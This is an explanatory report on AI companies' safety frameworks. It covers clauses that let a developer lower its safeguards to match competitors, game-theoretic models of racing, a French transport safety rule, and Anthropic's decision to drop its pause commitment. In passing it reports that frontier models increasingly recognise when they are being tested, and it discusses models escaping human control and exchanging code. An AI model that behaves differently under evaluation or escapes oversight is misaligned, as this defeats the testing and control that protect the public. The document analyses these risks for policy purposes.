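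Much of what a company knows about a competitor's model comes from the competitor, whose reports and press releases may leave things out, exaggerate performance or rely on tests that don't allow a direct comparison. Direct testing helps, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models. But testing has become less reliable, because frontier models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). If a company overestimates a competitor's model, it may lower its safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist yet.

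The company must then establish that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Williams and colleagues give several reasons why this may be even harder. Companies keep some safeguards secret, either to protect their business or to avoid helping attackers. Outside testers can see what a model refuses, but they may miss measures the developer took before release. Two developers may also achieve equal protection with quite different methods. Companies don't seem to have rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work, so they probably can't rank someone else's.

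A company that overestimates how dangerous a competitor's model is, or underestimates the competitor's safeguards, will think it has less to lose by cutting its own safeguards. Commercial pressure encourages both mistakes. Moderate doubts about each premise also add up. If a company is 80 percent sure that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own, and independently 80 percent sure that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, it should be only 64 percent sure of both.

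OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" the situation is demanding if the company takes it seriously. OpenAI may seldom be able to use the clause for a competitor's closed model, because it can't inspect the model's weights and internal safeguards.

### When a second weak model adds risk

Even if the company is right that the competitor's model is just as capable and has much weaker safeguards, cutting its own safeguards could still add risk, depending on the kind of harm. Williams and colleagues treat misuse, accidents and loss of control separately.

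In the case of misuse, consider a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon. Lowering safeguards on a second model makes no difference if three conditions hold, though Williams and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete:

- The terrorist knows about the competitor's weakly protected model.
- The terrorist can switch to it easily.
- The terrorist gains nothing by using both models together.

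They question whether attackers know which model to use. Information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and an attacker may just try the best-known assistant. As an invented example, suppose that 100 people want help with an attack. Sixty try the best-known model and give up when it refuses, while 40 keep looking until they find the one with the weakest safeguards. Only those 40 get help as long as the best-known model blocks everyone, but all 100 do if its developer lowers its safeguards to the competitor's level.

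OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement and supporting information. These are good for accountability, but attackers could also learn from them where to find a model with weaker safeguards, and that OpenAI's own model has become easier to misuse.

Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, but not all. An attacker may need expensive hardware and technical skill to run an open-weight model, whereas a commercial model works in a browser. Some attackers may already be using the company's own model and prefer to stay with it.

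They consider one condition unlikely to hold, which is that attackers gain nothing from combining models. Two models with slightly different strengths could be more useful together than either is alone. For example, one might be better at planning experiments and the other at explaining why an experiment failed. If only one has weak safeguards, the attacker gets only part of that help.

Neither side has much data on how attackers choose models. Williams and colleagues reason from how attackers would plausibly behave, and the companies' frameworks don't explain how they would check these conditions. But a company that wants to weaken a safeguard ought to have evidence that doing so is safe, so the lack of data counts more heavily against the companies.

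The argument is much weaker for accidents, in which a model harms people without anyone intending it. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice, help with suicide and "AI psychosis," a popular name for delusions that chatbot conversations may cause or worsen. The number of such cases probably grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. For example, a competitor with 100 million users might cause 10 serious cases per million, or 1,000 in total. A larger company with 500 million users and better safeguards might cause only 2 per million, also 1,000 in total. If the larger company lowered its safeguards to the competitor's level, its total would rise to 5,000. The competitor's cases wouldn't offset any of these, because they happen to other people.

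This rules out matching the weakest competitor as a general policy on safety. It doesn't count directly against the clauses themselves, because safety frameworks concern catastrophic harm and OpenAI's clause covers only the categories of danger its framework tracks.

The frameworks cover catastrophic accidents. Suppose two poorly safeguarded models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control and causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99 percent, almost double the risk from one model alone. If strong safeguards had kept the second model's risk at 0.1 percent, the total would have been about 1.1 percent, so weakening those safeguards adds about 0.9 percentage points.

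Independence is a strong assumption, as Krueger acknowledges. Developers use similar technology. If the 1 percent is the chance that a training method common to both companies is unsafe, then both models fail or neither does, and the total stays at 1 percent. The true total is probably between these two cases, and other effects could raise it. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might exchange code or amplify one another's harmful behavior, and Krueger thinks that more developers may mean fiercer competition and more risk-taking.

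A reader of Krueger's post gave an example in which one more developer adds little risk. Each developer has an 80 percent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and a 10 percent chance of having made it safe by then. The first to build one decides the outcome. With two developers, the chance of disaster is 86.4 percent. A third raises it by less than 3 percentage points, to 89.28 percent, but only because the other two have already made disaster very likely. Krueger accepted the correction and replied that the simple sum works better when the risks are small.

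His main objection is that a small share of an unacceptable risk may still be unacceptable. He counts between three and ten frontier developers, so each contributes roughly a third to a tenth of the total risk, and dividing a risk of human extinction by ten doesn't make it tolerable. He compares this to a laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, which would not be excused if another laboratory turned out to be equally careless. Williams and colleagues note that biologists do sometimes reason from marginal risk, since one more laboratory may add relatively little risk if several already work with a virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, and a regulator can refuse permission when the total risk becomes too high.

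Williams and colleagues conclude that no one should accept comparisons with competitors as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion. They also warn that companies that lower their safeguards may lose public trust and face legal liability. They promised further briefs on what companies and governments could do, but GovAI does not appear to have published any by early December 2026. Anthropic dropped its clause four months after the brief appeared, though it attributed the rewrite to the difficulty of acting alone rather than to a flaw in the marginal risk argument. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports a planned rewrite in which OpenAI could still change its own clause.

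### Models that anyone can download

The argument for lowering safeguards is strongest when the competitor's model has open weights. Anyone can download such a model, so a company can test what it can do instead of relying on the competitor's account. The company can also test the safeguards by trying to remove them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes, in discussing the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, that retraining a downloaded model on new examples can weaken its protections.

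According to the same framework, a new open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to a closed model that competes with an open one. If a determined attacker can get equally good instructions for a dangerous procedure from a free model, a filter on the commercial model may do little to stop them. The filter will still block biologists with harmless questions, so removing it would benefit them. The case for relaxing safeguards is even stronger for security against theft, the only kind of safeguard that Google DeepMind's permission covers.

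This defense covers only what the open model can do. If the company's own model is better at planning an attack or correcting mistakes, its safeguards still prevent some harm. The company therefore has to compare the two models on the dangerous task itself, with the open model's safeguards removed. According to the framework, most current evaluations don't make this comparison systematically. The defense also requires that attackers know about the open model and can run it, and it doesn't apply to accidents or loss of control.

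Open weights also make the baseline very hard to restore. A company that sells access to a closed model can put its filters back, as E did in the example when it returned to 40, but a developer can't recall an open model once people have copied it. If other companies have lowered their safeguards because of that model, the change will probably be permanent, since they can't expect the model to go away.

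The framework's recommendations could contribute to a gradual weakening of safety standards. It would require the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for models that equal them, and lighter measures for models well below them. This concentrates testing on the newest dangers. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model with a given dangerous ability could need an outside audit one year and only a simplified evaluation a few years later, even though it could help an attacker do the same things.

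### A transport rule against backsliding

Other industries also judge safety by comparison, with different results. European transport has a well-known principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. STRMTG, the French state service that oversees the safety of metros, trams and similar systems, explains how France applies the principle to them in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). A 2017 decree requires a new system, or any modified part of an existing one, to be at least as safe overall as what exists already. The comparison must take account of advances in good practice and of experience with similar systems.

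The French rule is also relative, since its requirements depend on what others have built. But it is meant to prevent any decline in safety, and it becomes stricter as good practice improves. It applies to changes to existing systems as well as to new ones, so it would have barred E from cutting its safeguards from 40 to 10.

STRMTG lets an operator compare its system with an existing one only where no relevant standards exist, and binding regulations always come first. The reference system must have a good record in service, and the state's inspectors must accept it. The operator must also understand the reference system thoroughly and identify every difference from its own. An AI company that cites a competitor's closed model could hardly do this, because it doesn't know how the competitor's safeguards work.

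STRMTG also forbids builders from justifying a new tramway by comparing its safety with that of road travel. Almost any new tramway would look good by that comparison, because road travel is more dangerous than rail. The builder of a slightly unsafe tramway could argue that it will save lives by drawing people out of their cars. The guide excludes this argument because it would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. A builder also may not offset a higher risk of derailments and other collective accidents with a lower risk to individual pedestrians. An AI company that justifies its safeguards by comparing them with those of a badly protected competitor is making much the same argument, but no inspector has the power to reject it.

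Frontier AI developers could not simply copy the rule, because nobody has records of AI catastrophes comparable to engineers' long experience of collisions and derailments. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework nonetheless contained a condition similar to the requirement of a good record. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the company might adjust its security levels if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks." The September 2025 passage that Williams and colleagues quote has no condition about whether the other models have caused harm. The earlier wording was better, though a few months without a known disaster is weak evidence that a model is safe.

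## Competition between developers of equal capability

The five developers in the earlier example cut their safeguards as far as their rules allowed, but the rules alone don't explain why they did. Developers usually make such cuts because of competition. Safety work takes staff, computing power and time, so a company that does less of it can release its models sooner.

Releasing a model late hurts a developer most under capability parity, when several developers' models are similar enough that a customer can replace one with another. A bank that can move its work to another company's model in a week has little reason to wait three months for a safer one. If only one model can do the work, the bank has to wait, so the developer has time to finish its tests.

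### A game with two developers

Suppose two equally capable developers compete for a market worth 10, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each gets 5. If only one is fast, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each fast developer adds an independent 10 percent chance of an accident that costs each developer L. If one developer is fast, the expected loss for each is 0.1 × L. If both are fast, the chance of an accident is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent, so the expected loss for each is 0.19 × L.

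| A developer's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff | L = 20 | L = 32 | L = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fast | Careful | 8 − 0.1L | 6 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Careful | Fast | 2 − 0.1L | 0 | −1.2 | −2 |
| Fast | Fast | 5 − 0.19L | 1.2 | −1.08 | −2.6 |

At L = 20, the two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by being fast, whatever the other does. A fast developer gets 6 instead of 5 if the other is careful, and 1.2 instead of 0 if the other is fast. Both therefore go fast and get 1.2 each, although they would get 5 each if both were careful.

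At L = 32, each developer does best by copying the other, whether the other is careful or fast, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. If both are fast, both expect to lose money, but neither gains by slowing down alone.

At L = 40, being careful always pays. Fear of the accident is enough, without any promise or law.

The second case begins at L = 30 and the third at about L = 33. These boundaries depend on how easily a fast developer can take customers from a careful one. If a fast developer could take 9 of the 10 points instead of 8, a developer with a careful rival would have reason to be careful too only if L exceeded 40.

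A large lead removes most of this pressure. Suppose one developer is so far ahead that it gets 7 points when careful and 8 when fast, whatever the follower does. At L = 20, going fast gains the leader 1 point but adds about 2 points of expected accident losses, so it stays careful. The follower can't win any customers by rushing, so it stays careful too.

Nobody knows how large L is for AI, and people disagree about which case applies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats the prisoner's dilemma as central to the case for racing, and objects that racing isn't in a racer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also rejects the prisoner's dilemma reading, and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of disaster.

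In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Both chief executives seem to prefer the outcome in which everyone is careful. Amodei's worry fits L = 20 better than L = 32, because at L = 32 an agreement would need no enforcement once each side trusted the other.

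### A promise to match

At L = 20, a promise can still keep both developers careful if each can see what the other does and believes the other's promises. Suppose A promises to be careful as long as B is, and to go fast if B does. B can no longer get 6 by going fast, because A would follow and both would end up with 1.2. B therefore stays careful and gets 5.

B can believe A's threat to go fast if B does, since A does better against a fast rival by going fast too. A's promise to be careful if B is careful is harder to believe, because A could get a payoff of 6 by going fast instead. So either B has to threaten to go fast if A does, or something outside the game, such as a contract or a law, has to make A keep its promise.

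A also has to react in time. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a year. If B goes fast, it earns at a yearly rate of 6 until A notices and follows, and at a rate of 1.2 after that. B gains by going fast if A takes more than nine and a half months to follow. In a real market, B would probably keep some of the customers it had won, so A would have to react sooner.

A third developer, C, can break the arrangement. If the market grows to 15, three careful developers still get 5 each. As before, a fast developer takes four times as much as a careful one, and L is 20. A and B have each promised to be careful if all the others are, but C goes fast regardless, so the condition fails. A and B then each do better by going fast, whatever the other does. When all three go fast, the chance of an accident rises to 27.1 percent, and each developer ends up with −0.42.

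A and B would have done better with promises that depended only on each other. They would have stayed careful and got 0.5 each, but C would have been rewarded with 8 for racing. A promise that depends on everyone gives C a strong reason to be careful, since C would get 5 instead of −0.42, but it works only if C believes that A and B will respond. Anthropic's matching clause depends on everyone, at least among developers of highly capable models.

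### When a lead makes a developer careful

In the best-known formal model of an AI race, safety depends directly on the size of the lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume that several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random from a range that starts at 0, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster.

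Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value a team places on a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader can be that safe because the second team then gains nothing by taking more risk to overtake it. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead accepts a 10 percent chance of disaster, and one that is 0.3 ahead accepts 70 percent. If the two best teams are equal, the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain. Halving the enmity would double the safety of the leader that is 0.3 ahead, to 0.6.

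This result is stark because the race has a single winner and a finishing line. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that being first may not bring much advantage because a late entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They still expect pressure to hurry in a perpetual race if the gaps between companies are small and being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

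*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that can deploy a technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is far behind, the follower doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a hostile follower that is fairly close may cut corners because it has no other way to win. In that case, catching up would reduce the shared risk. Parity is therefore not always the most dangerous position, although the model concerns states, and companies are seldom that hostile to each other.

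There is some experimental evidence for the danger from followers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Unsafe choices increased the risk to the person who made them, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Participants' choices depended partly on their appetite for risk, but also on early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind. They took these risks even though they would bear the harm themselves, so a risk that falls mostly on others would presumably restrain them less.

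A leader may also race if it expects no restraint in return. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. In one example, a firm with a small lead can slow down and let its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both are permanently safe. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader ends up about 1.5 percent worse off by slowing down than by racing from the start, so it races.

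The model has three ranges of danger, much like the two-developer game. In the low range, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing its behavior alone), but lasting restraint is not. In the middle range, both are equilibria, and in the high range, only restraint is. Unlike in the game at L = 20, two firms that race at low danger both earn more than they would by holding back, because the market grows as both advance. The firms therefore face no dilemma, though people outside them still bear some of the risk.

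### What developers know about each other

In the 2013 model, information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the model's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The chance is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both. A fully informed leader knows when its rival is close behind and gives up safety to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues note that at low enmity, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, but knowing nothing is never worse than either.

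In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a measure called decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 1, a performance lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning, and at 10 it gives more than 99 percent. In this model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close drastically reduce safety. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information about capability is usually safer than private information.

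Companies that sell similar models probably fall somewhere in between. Customers can switch quickly to a slightly better product, which makes small leads valuable, but several companies can stay in business at once.

Both models let each side choose its safety only once. If companies can react to each other, information has another use, because a company can make its restraint depend on a rival's only if it can see what the rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide their progress until they deploy a model. A firm that has agreed to advance at half speed but secretly works at full speed for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. In the middle range of danger, restraint therefore lasts only if the period of secrecy is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such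 as METR could shorten this period by reporting on models before release.

In their other model, from *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops does so permanently. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a certain point. If they find out too slowly, it can be rational for both never to stop, and disaster is then certain. A firm also has less reason to stop first if it suspects its rival will never stop. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that with faster news, a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop, so at intermediate levels of trust a modest improvement in transparency can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early.

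These results suggest that the kind of information developers get about each other matters. A developer may hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but proof that the rival is keeping a promise makes it safer to wait. An evaluator's report on an unreleased model could easily provide both kinds of information.

### More developers and safer methods

Adding competitors usually increases the risk in these models. In the 2013 example with full information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 percent. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find that when firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, each spends a larger share on speed as the number of firms grows.

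They also find that when there are more than a certain number of firms, they all race, even though each expects to end up worse off. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was still in the market, so the firm may as well stay in and hope to win. The two fast developers at L = 32 are in much the same position.

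In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a larger loss from ruin widens the range of conditions in which rational competitors deploy an AI even though society as a whole is worse off. In the game at L = 40, by contrast, the loss is large enough to stop the race. The paper's model has two identical players, and neither can choose how much to invest in safety.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period in which AI goes from automating the work of machine learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, the others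 slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that the companies race at the speed he assumes. The model therefore can't show that competition drives real companies. It does show that impatience and each company's disregard for the harm to the others would not, together, be enough to explain that speed.

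One of his results is that the chance to pull ahead, rather than equality itself, drives equally capable companies to race. If every company published its research findings immediately, all would be equally capable and none could gain an advantage by moving faster. Each would still bear the full danger of its own research, so they would all slow down to the pace of the common rule. In practice, he acknowledges, companies publish late and incompletely. What they publish also reaches foreign competitors.

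Competition between developers can offset some of the safety gained from better safety methods. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains this with a model by the political scientist Robert Trager and his co-authors, in which developers trade safety against performance. After a safety breakthrough, a developer can have the same performance at less risk, or more performance at the same risk as before. Competition pushes it toward more performance, which can offset the entire safety gain.

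The two-developer game can produce an even worse result. At L = 40 both developers are careful, and there is no risk. If a breakthrough then halves the chance that a fast developer causes an accident, from 10 to 5 percent, going fast becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Against a careful rival it brings 6, compared with 5 for being careful, and against a fast rival it brings 1.1, compared with 0. Both developers go fast, and the chance of an accident rises from zero to almost 10 percent. This happens only because careful developers in the game run no risk. Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in total risk highly unlikely in practice, and notes that a large enough breakthrough does improve safety. Small breakthroughs also help if developers are already working at the limit of performance, because they have little performance left to gain by taking risks.

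### Weakest links and best shots

How much one developer's care helps the others depends on how their efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) points out that the amount of a public good isn't always the sum of what everyone contributes. It can instead equal the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule), as when a sea wall protects only up to the height of its lowest section, or the largest (the best-shot rule).

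When models are interchangeable, protection against misuse depends almost entirely on the model with the weakest safeguards. In the earlier example with four biology filters, an attacker who knows all the models will use the one that blocks only 40 percent of dangerous questions. A developer that improves its filter from 90 to 95 percent adds no protection against that attacker, while the weakest developer could add 50 percentage points by going from 40 to 90. This applies less well to attackers who know only one model, and it doesn't apply to accidents.

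When protection is only as strong as the weakest contribution, there is little room for free riding, because a contributor that falls below the others lowers the total by its full shortfall. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in experiments that people free ride least under this rule and most under the best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution counts. This is mildly encouraging for matching promises among companies that all want to prevent misuse, but a single company that doesn't care can still keep protection low.

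Safety methods that anyone may copy are closer to a best-shot good. If one developer publishes an excellent filter, a second, slightly worse one adds little. Each developer then has some reason to wait for another to pay for the research.

### The race to the top

In a more hopeful theory, competition can raise safety standards. If customers prefer safer products, good engineers prefer careful employers and regulators trust companies with good records, a developer gains by being safer than its rivals, which then have to catch up. Anthropic had this in mind when it hoped other companies would copy its first policy.

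The reward for being careful might not have to be large. In the two-developer game at L = 20, if customers who value safety move more than 1.2 of the 10 points from a lone fast developer to its careful rival, being careful is the better choice whatever the other developer does. The fast developer would still have more than twice as many customers as the careful one.

Askell and colleagues describe the incentives companies have to make ordinary products safe. Customers avoid unsafe goods or pay less for them, accidents damage a company's reputation, and courts and regulators impose further costs. Staff at technology companies also care about the effects of what they build. But Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker for AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and companies tend to neglect harm to people who aren't their customers.

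Customers have especially little reason to demand protection against catastrophic risks. A company that uses a chatbot for customer service will notice if the chatbot insults people, but it gains almost nothing from a filter against biological weapons. If the company does medical research, the filter may get in the way of its work. Some customers would therefore pay to have less of this kind of safety.

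*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar split in a model of the AI supply chain. Competition generally pushes the firms that build products on a language model to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The company that supplies the language model may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value its safety work creates. Frontier developers correspond to the supplier, although many also sell products directly.

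The best evidence for a race to the top is that safety frameworks spread after Anthropic published its first. But companies may have copied the loopholes too, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI both added clauses about competitors within about six months of Anthropic's broad one. The timing is consistent with a race to the top or to the bottom, but it doesn't prove that one company's move caused the next.

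In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies also applied pressure by signing a statement on slowing AI development. According to Fudenberg and Koh, they urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools this would require. The statement shows that many employees want more caution, but they would have less need to ask a government if they expected the market to reward caution.

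Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier: developers trust each other, gain a lot if all cooperate, lose a lot if none does, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by cheating. Most of these correspond to payoffs in the game. Rewards from customers and staff would help with the last two, since they leave a careful developer with more of the market when its rival goes fast.

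### How close developers are

The most direct measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones. The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of capability. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models on this index. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measurements give different figures, partly because of the tests they use. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which the gap peaked at almost ten months around the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. By mid-2026, the best open model, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with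 private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide, and open models may be further behind than the indexes suggest.

Customers have few suppliers of closed models to choose from. The AI newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers. The companies' announcements about thresholds don't show how close the providers are in capability, because OpenAI's was about cyberattacks and Anthropic's was about automated research, and each company used its own definition.

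Both sides have released new models since these measurements, so the gaps may differ somewhat in December 2026. A model that lags by a few months is still as good as the leader for customers whose work the best model could already do a few months ago, but not for those with the hardest tasks. Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up."

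A few months is also a short time for safety work. If a closed developer delays a model by half a year to improve its safeguards, an open model may match it before the release. The open model's developer resembles C in the three-developer game, except that it couldn't return to being careful. Models that trail the leaders can still do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report in which the open model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

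## Whether a developer should bind itself alone

In the two-developer game at L = 20, a careful developer whose rival goes fast gets 0, the worst possible payoff. A developer that makes an absolute commitment accepts this risk in advance. Anthropic had made the best-known commitment of this kind and gave it up on February 24, 2026. Its staff and critics then argued in unusual detail about whether a company should hold itself to a standard that its competitors may ignore.

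### What Anthropic gave up

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic set out what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. It could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security met the ASL-3 standard.

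Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. It kept the safeguards already in place, and GovAI points out that only the promises about future models became weaker. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it might lower if competitors were lax. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old promise with the recommendations for the whole industry, the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Roadmap is a public list of safety goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. The goals are not binding, but the company will try not to weaken one just because it can't reach it. The Risk Reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if they add significant risk. According to GovAI, no other frontier developer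 gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

Anthropic has met some of the Roadmap's goals. By April 2026, it had launched its planned research projects on security and finished a report on how keeping more data could improve its safeguards. In October it met a harder goal by developing an internal method for finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of outsiders in its reward program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the target date for this goal as January 1, 2027, and shows that the company was only moderately confident of meeting it when it set the goal. So a company can do difficult safety work without threatening to stop training. But Anthropic chose these goals partly because it thought it could reach them, it judged the results itself, and none of the three required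 it to hold back a model.

### The case against a lone pause

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the highest safety requirements alone. As an example of the last, it cited RAND's security level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND thinks this level is currently impossible and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

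Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models. He added that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (CP24, 2026).

The fullest defense came from Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy. He had helped METR develop the original idea of such policies in 2023, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is well placed to know why the policy changed, but he isn't a neutral witness, since he works for the company and is married to its president. His argument and the company's rest on four premises:

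- The total risk from AI depends on what all developers do.
- If one developer pauses alone, less careful developers take the lead.
- A developer that falls behind the frontier loses its ability to do useful safety research and to influence others.
- The evidence of danger will be unclear for a long time, so a lone pause won't persuade others to stop.

If all four are true, a developer that pauses alone achieves little and may make the world less safe. Anthropic kept the first three in version 3.4 of its policy.

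### Who takes the lead

Few people dispute that the total risk depends on every developer, but there is disagreement about what this means for one company. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, objects that "reality does not grade on a curve," meaning that a dangerous model is still dangerous even if a competitor's is worse. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, has acknowledged the moral case for simply not exposing the world to a material risk of extinction.

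Whether pausing alone reduces the risk of catastrophe depends partly on how the danger arises. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it goes ahead and a 1 percent chance if it first pauses to improve its safeguards. A less careful rival has a 5 percent chance. If the danger comes only from the first developer to build a very powerful system, the risk after a pause is 1 percent if the careful developer keeps its lead and 5 percent if it doesn't. Pausing is then safer only if the chance of losing the lead is below 50 percent.

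If either developer's system can cause a catastrophe on its own, the rival's 5 percent risk remains whether or not the other developer pauses. The pause cuts the total risk from about 7.9 percent to about 6 percent, unless the rival becomes more reckless in response. Anthropic's argument therefore works better for a race with one winner than for risks that add up across companies.

The length of the pause also matters. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years the company would reach thresholds generally understood to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down about as much. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so Anthropic would almost certainly lose its lead if it paused for several years. This is a strong argument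 against an unlimited promise to pause, but not against a promise to pause for, say, three months.

Karnofsky doesn't think the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity, and that the pause would probably help them raise money and recruit staff. In the three-developer game, they would be like developer C, which races whatever the others do.

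But a developer that gives up its own limits to keep pace with a reckless rival becomes less careful itself. If hurrying raised the careful developer's risk in the example from 3 to 5 percent, the world would gain nothing from its staying ahead. Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic was arguably in the lead in early 2026. He objects that Anthropic's old policy let it lower its safeguards only in response to another developer, but under the new one it may be the first to pass a threshold. The lead clause in Appendix A only partly limits this.

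### Research and influence at the frontier

A company that trains the most capable models can study dangers that appear first in those models. Karnofsky adds that the company leading a race is the most credible one to propose that everyone stop, because a company that is losing has an obvious selfish reason to want that.

This influence helps only if the company uses it. GovAI argues that if the core problem is collective action, then by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and that its efforts seem to fall short. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's leaders have rarely described the situation with enough urgency. However, Anthropic had recently given $20 million to a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards, according to CP24. Amodei went further in November 2026 by proposing principles for AI legislation.

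The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that once a company decides the race is better with it than without it, the company can never decide not to race. Such a company could use its reasoning to justify continuing at almost any level of danger.

Karnofsky replies that a developer could be right to pause alone in some circumstances. He has a private document describing them but isn't confident that he could turn it into a good rule, because too much depends on politics and on what evidence others would find convincing. He also doubts that any frontier developer would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this one.

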